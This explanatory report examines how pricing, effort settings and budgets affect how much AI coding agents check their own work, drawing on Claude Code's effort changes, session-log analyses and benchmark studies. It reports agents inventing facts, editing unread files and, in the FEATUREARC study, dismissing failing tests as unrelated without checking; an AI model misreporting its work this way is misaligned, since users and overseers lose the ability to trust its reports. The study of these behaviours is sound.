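Whole agent runs may gain much less speed for the money. The software company WorkOS ran one task four times with OpenAI's priority tier, now called fast mode, and four times without it. The median time fell from 1,544 to 1,052 seconds with the priority tier. WorkOS calculated from published prices that the cost rose from $10.73 to $20.36 a run, assuming that the doubled rate applied to every token. That is about $70 for each hour saved, a rough estimate because there were only four runs at each speed.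 Whole runs gain less because the surcharge applies to all the context the agent rereads, while only part of the run gets faster.

Faster output may do little to speed up checks that run tests. If a test suite takes three minutes and the model writes for 10 seconds, output at 2.5 times the speed shortens the check from 190 seconds to 184. Anthropic also notes that fast mode mainly raises output speed and does less to shorten the wait before the first token, which an agent faces in every round. Paying for speed therefore helps a long unaided review more than most evidence-based checks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic recommended standard speed for long autonomous runs when it launched the service.

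Much faster hardware could let agents do more checking during a conversation. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. At that speed, the 4,000-token review takes about five seconds, and a voice agent can generate 750 tokens in its one second, enough for a short check. OpenAI lists voice and customer support among the intended uses. The August preview was open only to selected customers, and OpenAI has since extended the mode to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

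### The Claude Code default of March 2026

Coding agents fall between voice agents and overnight jobs, since some developers leave them to work alone and others watch. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort level to high. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes later complaints that the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. The model also used a disproportionate number of tokens in those sessions.

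In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but greatly reduced delay on most tasks. It also avoided occasional very long waits and let subscribers do more within their usage limits. On March 4, the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog inside the product.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change. It added a startup notice and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for a single message, but most users stayed on medium effort. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, and later called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff". Users had told the company they would rather start from higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

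It is hard to tell what the users who stayed on medium wanted, because some may have liked the speed while others hadn't noticed the change. One user told Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in an online discussion that they learned of it only after the output got much worse and they had lost perhaps a day's work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that Pro subscribers couldn't change the effort level in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Some customers canceled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026), though by then they had other complaints besides the default.

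Anthropic's motive is also disputed. Nolan described widespread speculation that the company was short of computing capacity, since it had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to serve demand. Lower effort reduces waiting, tokens and computation together, so the change alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted to speed up responses or save capacity. Anthropic does acknowledge that it knowingly gave up some quality to make the product faster. Lower effort means fewer checks by design, so the change probably reduced checking too, but the company published no count of test runs or re-readings before and after March 4.

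Two other attempts to save resources went wrong in the following weeks. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits, which makes it harder to check them against the original plan. The repeated deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, and Anthropic believes this used up customers' limits faster than expected. Willison (April 2026) estimated that he spends more time in sessions he has left idle than in new ones, so the bug would have badly affected users like him. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

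On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. None of the three changes affected developers who used the models directly through the API.

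### The session logs

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, drew wide attention to the complaints when she posted an analysis of Claude Code sessions on GitHub. Ben Vanik (2026) published a copy in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls on four programming projects between January 30 and April 1.

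| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to unread files | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

By March, a third of the edits went into unread files, meaning files the model hadn't opened in its recent tool calls. The model sometimes put new code between a comment and the function that the comment described, an error it could have avoided by reading the file.

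Reading a file before editing it is a reasonable sign of care, because an agent that reads the surrounding code can find out whether its plan fits. But it isn't quite self-verification, since the work doesn't exist yet. The published tables don't include test runs or re-readings after an edit, so they don't directly measure how much the agent checked finished work.

The weekly figures are more useful than the three periods for finding a cause.

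| Week beginning | File reads per edit | What changed that week |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Default effort drops to medium |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Caching bug begins |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the last full week before Anthropic lowered the default, accounting for about three quarters of the drop from 6.6 to 2.0. The caching bug can't explain the drop either, because the comparison ends on March 23, three days before the bug appeared.

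The estimates of reasoning length also suggest that the new default did not sharply reduce reasoning in these sessions. The analysis estimated the length of each block of reasoning in the logs from the length of its signature, since the two have a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters up to February 8, 720 in late February, about 560 in the first five days of March, and about 600 from March 12 onward. A sharp reduction caused by the new default should appear as a second drop after March 4, but the estimates show no such drop.

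Adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason about each step, fits the timing better. Anthropic made it the default for Opus 4.6 on February 9. Yet the steepest fall in the weekly table, from 21.8 to 6.3, came before that date. Although the first figure comes from only three days of logs and may mean little, the fall shows how much the ratio can move without any known change of setting.

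The work also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, and the recorded requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages in the tables imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the last. A quarter of the March requests came from helper agents. If a helper reads a file and the main agent edits it, the edit may count as unread even though the main agent has the helper's report. But the big expansion came in March, too late to explain the decline in February.

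Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis, which ends with an appeal to Anthropic to restore the model's ability to think. Anyone with the logs could repeat the counts of reads and edits, but the interpretation deserves less trust. One of the strongest-looking results comes from a script for catching excuses and early stopping, which fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. Vanik built the script in response to such incidents, so the lack of earlier detections is weak evidence.

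The early records may also be incomplete. Vanik notes that Claude had deleted logs of much of his January work. The tables imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12, but the analysis records only about 1,600 requests for January and February together. That would be ten tool calls per request, compared with at most two in March.

The main cause given in the analysis is a different change, which hid the model's reasoning from users in early March. Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, not the reasoning or its budget, and that it saved time because the software no longer had to produce summaries. He suggested that Claude may have mistaken the absence of reasoning in the stored transcripts for evidence that none had taken place. That objection is weaker against the February estimates, which predate the change.

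To explain the February decline, Cherny pointed to adaptive thinking and the medium-effort default, but he dated that default to March 3, too late to affect February. He defended medium effort as the best balance of intelligence, delay and cost for most users and said Anthropic should ideally have chosen it from the start. He also promised to test high effort as the default for business customers, who might accept more delay and token use for more reasoning.

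A later exchange suggests that adaptive thinking was part of the problem. Another user sent in session records, and Cherny read five transcripts. Every request had run at high effort, so the lower default wasn't responsible. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. On Cherny's advice, the user switched adaptive thinking off, but soon reported similar failures. Nolan reported that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also said on X that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes at maximum effort.

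The change of default may have somewhat worsened the decline in Vanik's sessions, but it can't have started the decline. His logs stop on April 1, six days before Anthropic restored high effort, so they can't show whether the agent resumed reading files before editing them.

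## Who pays for a check under different pricing plans

People choose effort levels, limits and timeouts partly to control a bill, and the pricing plan determines how a check affects that bill. The same test run can cost the user eight cents, cost the user nothing, or reduce the profit of the company that sells the agent.

Suppose an agent has finished work that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost the buyer $50. As in the earlier example, a test run costs $0.076 at list price and raises the chance of a right result by 0.041, so it is worth 0.041 × $50, or $2.05, to the buyer. Suppose also that the computation costs the seller half the list price, or $0.038. Four kinds of contract divide these costs and gains as follows.

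| Contract | Buyer pays for the check | Buyer's net gain | Seller's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per token | $0.076 | $1.97 | $0.04 |
| Flat subscription, below its limit | nothing | $2.05 | −$0.04 |
| $0.99 per completed task | up to $0.04 | $2.01 to $2.05 | −$0.08 to −$0.04 |
| Separate review at $1.25 | $1.25 | $0.80 | $0.63 |

The figures for completed tasks assume that the agent's seller buys tokens at list price. The figures for the separate review assume that the review succeeds as often as the test run. The buyer benefits from the check under every contract, but among sellers, only those selling tokens or reviews profit from it.

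### Payment per token

Developers who build their own agents usually pay for tokens. In *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, Gupta (2026) studied public price pages in September 2026 and found that OpenAI and Anthropic require developers to buy credit in advance, while six other sellers of model access bill afterwards. Either way, the buyer pays for every check, and the provider earns its margin even if the check finds nothing. When an agent needlessly reruns the same tests, the buyer loses $0.076 and the provider makes about $0.04.

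*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models this incentive formally. Test-time compute is the computation a language model does while answering, including its reasoning and any extra attempts. In the paper's model, each provider chooses how much compute to use on a task. More compute never lowers average quality, and it raises both the price and the provider's profit per answer. Users compare the dollar value of each provider's average quality with its price.

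In one example, a provider charges 25% more than its costs, and the user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02.

| Provider's choice | Accuracy | User's gain after paying | Provider's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute | 70% | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| More compute | 90% | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The user would gain about $0.38 from the only rival's best offer, so the user stays with this provider in both cases. The provider chooses more compute because that quadruples its profit, although it leaves the user and provider together $0.35 worse off.

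More generally, if users always take the best offer, the provider that can offer the most value wins all of them and chooses

θ₁ = max{θ : V₁(θ) > V₂*},

where θ is the amount of compute, V₁(θ) is the value it offers users at that amount, and V₂* is the most that any rival can offer. It uses as much compute as it can while still beating every rival, so a close rival leaves it less room for waste.

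Artola Velasco and colleagues estimated the waste in simulated markets of small open models. In one market, nine models answered school mathematics problems by generating up to 64 answers and keeping the one that a scoring model ranked highest. The total gain to users and providers was 16% below the best possible. In a market of three reasoning models, the shortfall was about 0.6%. They proposed an auction in which the user's payment depends on the runner-up's offer, so the winner profits from extra compute only if the added quality is worth more than the compute costs. In the nine-model market, the auction reduced the number of answers per question from 16 to two.

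The prediction depends on the provider being free to choose how much compute to use. With current agents, the developer chooses an effort level and can see the token count, though the provider decides in training what each level means. Some provider practices also go against the prediction, such as OpenAI's prompt for reducing GPT-6 Astra's testing and Anthropic's warning against setting effort too high. A provider may give up some token sales to keep its customers, and the model behind the prediction leaves out such long-term considerations.

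Payment per token can also reward low quality. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) considers a provider that charges a fixed rate per token and runs the model where the user can't see it. Because a model's output varies at random, the user may not be able to tell which model wrote a text, so the provider can increase its profit by secretly using a cheaper one. In the paper's example, a healthcare company pays for the most advanced model to summarize medical notes but can't easily judge whether the summaries came from it.

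In the test-run example, substituting a model that costs the provider $0.01 to run instead of $0.038 would raise its profit from $0.038 to $0.066 without changing the bill. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit study that found such substitution hard to detect from responses alone. The higher profit gives providers a motive to substitute cheaper models, but it isn't evidence that any particular provider does.

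A seller paid by the token gains from producing more tokens and from producing each one more cheaply. Unaided reviews give the seller the most room to do this, because they often consist of reasoning that the buyer can't read. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest provider can misreport the number of tokens, because the provider sees the whole process while the user sees only the output. Test runs are harder to fake, since they leave a command and a report that the buyer can inspect.

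### Flat subscriptions with usage limits

Gupta found prices for 29 products from leading AI companies and no public price for another 23. Of the 29, 16 used a subscription with a usage limit. Until a subscriber reaches that limit, the provider pays for every check. An agent that does 30 of the example's test runs on each of 21 working days uses about $24 of computation a month on checks alone, more than a $20 subscription brings in.

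The provider therefore saves money when its agent checks less. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues more generally that subscriptions can reward settling for lower quality, while payment per token can reward wordiness. But the provider can also lose subscribers because of mistakes. At the example's success rates, a check that costs the provider $0.038 pays for itself if each error would cost it more than about $0.93 in future profit. A provider that expects to lose a few dollars from each serious error would still want its agent to run the tests.

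Gupta records that Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in July 2025, aimed at heavy users of Claude Code and affecting fewer than 5% of subscribers. When subscribers are near the limit, a check uses up allowance they could use for other work. Customers on the Max plan could buy more usage at standard token rates. Once they do, they pay for each check and Anthropic earns a margin on it.

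The code-hosting site GitHub made a similar change for everyone on a monthly plan of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing?* explains that before June 1, 2026, each interaction used one "premium request", multiplied by a factor for the model. An agent could run the tests once or fifty times within a request at the same price. GitHub (2026) said a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost but could no longer do so.

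Copilot now charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's listed rates. The $10 monthly plan includes $10 of credit, enough for about 130 of the example's test runs if the subscriber spends it on nothing else. Previously, a user who ran out could continue on a cheaper model, but GitHub has removed that option. Subscribers now have a reason to limit checks. GitHub has less reason to limit them, and it promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing began.

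Individual subscribers with annual plans keep the old billing until their plans expire, though GitHub raised the model multipliers for them. Some customers therefore pay for each extra check, while others using the same product don't. Comparing how often the two groups' agents run tests could show whether the price matters, if the comparison accounted for other differences between the groups. GitHub's announcement doesn't include these figures.

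*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) compares metered and fixed prices using measurements from 106 coding tasks. One service generated a single candidate program per task, and another generated eight. Each delivered the first program to pass a fixed set of tests, or nothing if none passed. The metered price included charges for reasoning and rejected candidates. The fixed price was the average of the two services' metered bills. Feng and Stiller assumed that users would buy either service and that the company selling the model would give half its revenue to the cloud company running it.

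With Qwen3.8 in its non-reasoning mode, the suppliers chose eight candidates under metered billing and one under fixed pricing. Under metered billing, half the bill covered the cloud company's costs for eight candidates but not for one. Under fixed pricing, half the revenue covered those costs for one candidate but not for eight. When tasks were processed one at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the bill by about eight but costs by only 1.3 to 2 across the three models with published prices.

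More computation didn't always make users and suppliers better off overall. In one run, the extra candidates led to 19 more correct programs and eight more incorrect ones. If an incorrect program costs the user $1 and waiting costs nothing, eight candidates are worthwhile only when a correct program is worth more than about $0.52. The suppliers' choices also depend on the assumed prices. With the other assumptions unchanged, they choose eight candidates under one plan and one under the other only if the cloud company receives between about 39% and 60% of the revenue. For Qwen3.5, the suppliers offered no service under either plan.

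### Payment per completed task

Some companies charge for each task their agent completes and pay for the tokens out of that fee. Gupta found this pricing only in customer service, where buyer and seller can agree on what counts as solving a problem. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its support agent, Fin, resolves. The fee stays the same however many actions Fin takes, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

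An extra check therefore brings in money only if it makes Intercom more likely to receive the fee. Even if customers never paid for a wrong answer, a check like the example's test run would add only about $0.04 to Intercom's expected revenue. The fee would have to be above $1.85 for the added revenue to cover the check's cost.

*Zendesk AI agents* (Kira, 2026) lists a rival's price as $1.50 per resolution for customers who commit in advance and $2.00 for those who don't, so only the higher price would cover the check. With a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, the test run would cost about $0.02, and Intercom would gain from the check if at least half of all wrong answers went unpaid.

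Intercom may still collect the fee for many wrong answers. It counts a conversation as resolved when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if the customer was frustrated. It does cancel the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and hands over to a person. But a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to come back until the mistake causes trouble.

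The rules also make it financially safer for Intercom if Fin answers than if it asks a clarifying question. Intercom earns $0.99 if Fin guesses and the customer leaves, but nothing if Fin asks a question and the customer doesn't reply. Like an evidence-based check, a clarifying question can expose a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Sher describes only the billing rules, so it is unknown whether they affect how often Fin asks questions.

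Zendesk, the higher-priced rival, includes a check in its contract. Once a customer hasn't followed up for 72 hours, a language model assesses whether the agent resolved the request. Conversations that fail don't count against the buyer's allowance, which gives Zendesk a reason to get answers right. But the assessment is based only on the text of the conversation, so a convincing answer that misstates the refund policy could pass. The check also comes too late to improve the answer, and Zendesk runs it even though the result determines what Zendesk can charge.

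Saig, Garbuz and colleagues point out that it costs buyers money to judge the work themselves, and that the results are noisy. A provider might use an expensive model and still receive a poor evaluation by chance. In the contracts they study, the buyer first sees a cheap signal, such as the length of a response, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. Paying by results therefore shifts some of the cost of checking to the buyer.

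### Review as a separate product

When a separate reviewer checks the code, the check has a visible price. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main program. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per Anthropic engineer had grown 200% in a year, which made review a bottleneck, and customers reported the same problem. Anthropic began selling its review service in March 2026.

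Cursor, the code editor company, gives the price of its rival service, Bugbot, in *Updates to Bugbot for Teams and Individuals* (2026). CostBench lists prices for two more rivals in *All CodeRabbit Plans & Pricing* and *All Greptile Plans & Pricing*.

| Review service | Price | Cost of more reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Code Review | $15–25 per review on average | each review adds to the bill |
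| Cursor Bugbot | $1.00–1.50 per run on average | each run uses allowance or adds to the bill |
| GitHub Copilot code review | token credits plus machine time | each review uses both |
| CodeRabbit | $24 or $48 per user a month | reviews stop at the plan's limit unless the customer buys more |
| Greptile | $30 per user a month, with 50 credits | $1 per extra credit |

These services differ in how thoroughly they review code, so a lower price doesn't necessarily mean better value. With the example's success rates, a $1.25 review leaves the buyer $0.80 better off, while a $20 review leaves the buyer $17.95 worse off. The seller profits from frequent reviews in both cases. Anthropic lets customers choose one review per pull request, a review after every update, or reviews only on request, and warns that reviewing every update multiplies the cost.

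Cursor used to charge $40 per user a month for Bugbot. In *Bugbot Pricing Feedback*, on Cursor's forum, a reply defending the flat price said its purpose was to make it easy to review every commit, or saved change, on every pull request. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it would charge by usage, starting at each existing customer's first renewal after June 8. The old fee would buy about 27 to 40 runs at the new prices.

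One developer complained in *The new usage-based Bugbot pricing punishes iterative workflows and power users* that 20 pull requests a month with seven runs each would now cost roughly $150 to $200, and said this encouraged users to run a single review just before merging. Another user in the thread had turned Bugbot off because the charges were rising without explanation. These accounts are direct evidence that pricing can reduce checking, but they come from only two dissatisfied customers. A developer who needs ten reviews a month would pay $10 to $15 under the new plan and might start using Bugbot because of it.

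Usage billing also allowed Cursor to offer deeper reviews. In its internal runs, Bugbot found 35% more bugs at high effort, and developers still fixed 80% of them before merging. Under the flat fee, Cursor would have paid for that extra work itself. For individual subscribers, though, *Confusion of Bugbot Pricing* explains that reviews first use up the included allowance, which also covers writing code.

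According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the person who requests a Copilot review pays for its tokens, while the machine time counts against the repository, the project's shared store of code. One developer's credits therefore pay for a check that benefits the whole team. GitHub also selects the review model automatically and doesn't disclose which one it used. This resembles the hidden-quality problem that Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen describe, except that GitHub charges the selected model's rates, so choosing a cheaper model also lowers the customer's bill.

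Pricing in this market changes quickly. *AI code review · billing model comparison* (2026), by Codacy, another company that sells code review, found that three of five vendors changed how they charge between April and June 2026.

### Company token budgets

Employers have become much more concerned about these bills. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports a survey by the FinOps Foundation, an organization for people who manage technology costs. Some 98% of respondents said they manage AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. Managing spending can mean only tracking it, so the figure doesn't show how many employers impose a cap.

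Copilot's new billing lets administrators set budgets for a whole company, a cost center or a single user. Companies can also pool credits across employees, so someone who tests heavily can use what others leave unused. When the pool runs out, the company can pay for more credits at the listed rates or stop further spending.

Some review services stop checking code when a customer reaches a limit. When a customer reaches its monthly spending cap for Code Review, Anthropic skips the review and posts a comment on the pull request, but the skipped review doesn't block merging. CodeRabbit also stops reviewing when a customer reaches its plan's limit. Sopala (2026), in *Your plan has a limit. Your sprint doesn't have to*, acknowledges that a team may then wonder whether to merge without a review, and promotes a paid add-on that lets reviews continue. Neither company says how often customers reach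 these limits.

Budgets can also affect checks within an agent's run. Microsoft describes TokenOps, software that tracks the cost of a run and intervenes before the next request to a model. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to "answer from what you have". At the limit, it stops the run. The message discourages further searches and tests, even when one more tool call would expose a mistake. But the message can also prevent waste. In Microsoft's demonstration, a research agent kept searching because the results were garbled, and more searching wouldn't have helped.

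Across 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014. The share of runs that finished within the spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it reports neither accuracy nor the number of checks. An agent that stopped looking for evidence and gave a wrong answer within its budget would still count as having finished.

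## How much checking agents have been observed to do

Prices and limits affect how much checking an agent can do. To find out how much it actually does, researchers record agents' runs and count the checking steps. Most of these studies use software benchmark tasks, and their results depend heavily on what each one counts as checking.

### Rounds and tokens

Bai and colleagues sorted the rounds of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, into five phases.

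| Phase | What the agent does | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | plans, prepares and reproduces the problem | 10.0% |
| Explore | searches and reads code to find the cause | 30.4% |
| Fix | edits and debugs | 33.5% |
| Validate | runs tests and looks for new faults | 16.6% |
| Closeout | makes final checks, cleans up and summarizes | 9.5% |

Validation took up about one round in six. Checking as a whole probably took up more, because debugging and the final checks also help the agent find out whether its work is right. Counting all of the Fix and Closeout phases as checking would bring the share to 60%, but those phases include a lot of ordinary editing.

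In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) found a much larger share in ChatDev, a harness in which several agents act as the staff of a software company. They ran it with GPT-5 on 30 small projects, from a Fibonacci calculator to a chess game. Code review used 59.4% of the tokens on average, and writing the first version of the code used 8.6%.

Part of the gap comes from counting tokens instead of rounds, since late rounds carry more context. Suppose Sonnet 4.5's phases ran strictly in order and its context grew evenly. Validation would then run from about 74% to 90% of the way through the rounds. Because the tokens processed grow with the square of the number of rounds, its share of them would be

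0.905² − 0.739² = 0.27,

or 27%. That is well above 16.6% but still less than half of ChatDev's figure.

The design of the harness probably explains much of the rest. ChatDev schedules a review phase in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent pass the full code back and forth, while Sonnet 4.5 decided when to test. The review phase also includes revising the code, which Bai and colleagues would count as fixing. ChatDev writes its programs from scratch, so it has no existing code to explore, whereas Sonnet 4.5 used 30% of its rounds for exploration.

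ChatDev's review uses many tokens but doesn't necessarily gather much evidence, because it is a discussion of the code. A separate testing phase looks for faults by running the program, but it ran in only 12 of the 30 projects, where it took about 10% of the tokens. The study covers one harness and one model, but the pattern may be more general. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared seven harnesses in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks*. Planning and reflection dominated the cost when several agents worked together, while most of the cost for single agents came from carrying out steps and editing.

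### Cheap and expensive runs on the same issue

Bai and colleagues also tested whether more expensive runs were more accurate. They had eight models each attempt every issue four times, then ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. When they ranked runs by output tokens alone, accuracy declined among the runs with the most output tokens.

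In the most expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. Some of the repeated views may have been checks, since an agent has good reason to reread a file it has just changed, but Bai and colleagues consider many of them potentially redundant. Comparing runs on the same issue removes differences in difficulty, but a run may still cost more because the agent made an early mistake and struggled to recover. The result therefore doesn't show that extra checking is useless.

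The models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on issues they failed to solve. All eight solved 230 of the issues, and none solved another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens per issue on the unsolved group than on the solved group, but Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents can't reliably recognize when they are unable to solve a task, so they keep retrying and rereading.

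### Different models under the same limits

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each build the same task-management program 15 times. Every model had the same tools and a limit of 50 turns. The harness recorded whether the agent compiled its code, which finds certain errors without running the program, and whether it ran a demo that exercised the finished program.

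| Model | Trials in which it ran the demo | Compiler runs per trial | Tokens per trial | Quality score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 5.1 | 640,000 | 8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 8.6 | 735,000 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 4.1 | 248,000 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 4.7 | 225,000 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.7 | 329,000 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 2.1 | 223,000 | 6.4 |

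The demo rate is only loosely related to the quality scores, though Canedo treats it as a sign of a model's capability. Haiku 4.5 ran the demo more often than GPT-5 but produced worse programs. The rate is more closely related to which company trained the model. Both Anthropic models ran the demo in at least 80% of trials, both OpenAI models in about half or fewer, and both Google models in 20% or fewer. Within each company, the larger model ran it more often.

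The turn limit doesn't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran the demo, since the model stopped after 12.5 turns on average. It usually compiled its code, which is a form of checking but doesn't show whether the whole program works. The samples are small and cover older models on one program. With 15 trials each, GPT-5's 53% is eight trials and GPT-5-mini's 40% is six.

A much larger collection of runs shows that such differences are common. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) covers 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, harness and settings on recent software issues. Its parser sorted tool calls into types such as searching, editing and testing, and matched the consensus of six language models on 82% of a sample of 500 calls.

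They then found 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and solved the same share of issues to within one percentage point. They compared each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the agents clearly differed on at least three measures. Random halves of a single agent's runs differed on at least three measures less than 1% of the time. Agents can therefore reach similar success rates with different amounts of work.

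Three case studies compare the test runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on issues that both models solved in all five attempts.

| Project | Test runs, Opus 5 | Test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | All actions, Opus 5 | All actions, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypsa | 12.4 | 3.4 | 62.4 | 15.0 |
| ytmusicapi | 6.6 | 4.6 | 67.2 | 11.6 |
| lsdb | 9.2 | 3.6 | 69.8 | 20.2 |

Opus 5 ran more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three issues, but it also did more of everything else. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more tests per 100 actions on each issue: 23 against 20, 40 against 10, and 18 against 13.

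After its last edit in the illustrated lsdb run, Opus 5 ran the relevant test, then the project's whole test suite, and checked which files had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol ran one relevant test and stopped. At the earlier example's price of about $0.08 a test run, the 5.6 extra runs on that issue would cost about $0.43. The extra runs didn't improve the success rate, but the researchers chose these cases partly because both models always succeeded on them.

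Across a panel of 110 issues, Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Badertdinov and Golubev don't report an average number of test runs for either model on that panel, so the case studies can't establish how large the difference in test runs usually is.

### What higher effort adds

Badertdinov and Golubev also ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at four effort levels, twice on each of the 110 issues. These runs provide some of the numbers missing from Anthropic's descriptions of the effort setting.

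| Per run | Low | Medium | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Test runs | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Runs that inspect the changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

Agents took 74% more actions at xhigh effort than at low effort, and more than half of the extra actions were exploring and reading. Test runs increased by only an estimated 0.7 (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 2.3). This doesn't rule out a real increase, but it gives little support to the idea that low effort saves money mainly by running fewer tests.

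At xhigh effort, the agent inspected its changes after its last edit in two thirds of runs, compared with one in eight at low effort. It usually did this with a command that lists the changed files or shows the changed lines. The list can reveal a file left behind by accident, but the changed lines are mostly text the model has just written, so this check is close to an unaided review. Higher effort had no clear effect on the number of tests in these runs.

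This complicates Anthropic's statement that Claude runs more tests at higher effort. Software benchmarks may be a special case, because they nearly always give agents a reason to test. On other work, low effort might remove more of the evidence-based checks. Counts of test runs also leave out what each test covers, so an agent at higher effort could run better tests without running more of them.

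### What agents do last

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at the last test result before an agent stopped. They gave ten agents 73 software features to build in stages, each extending the agent's earlier code. An agent could test its work in any way and had up to four hours per stage. Hidden tests then determined whether the new behavior worked, but the agent never saw the results.

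| Agent's model | Stages ending with the agent's own test passing | Of those, passed hidden tests of new behavior | All stages that passed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.3% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| All ten | 73.8% | 52.7% | 50.4% |

Most stages ended with a passing test, so agents usually checked their work. But passing was only weakly related to whether the work was right. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage, 52.9% of those whose last test passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those whose last test failed.

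Many of the agents' tests repeated the misunderstanding in the code. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every stated requirement and saw its last test pass, yet failed the hidden tests. The most common causes were faulty logic and misread instructions. In 34 of 60 such stages sampled, the specification explicitly stated the behavior that the first failed hidden test checked, and in another 12 it implied that behavior. Mismatched names and similar faults, which an agent is likely to repeat in its own test, account for about 140 of the 1,304 failed stages.

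Agents also discounted evidence against their work. The last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of those the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the failure was already there, but the agent did that in only 23 of those 321 cases. The check takes only a few commands, so inference cost can hardly explain why agents skipped it 93% of the time.

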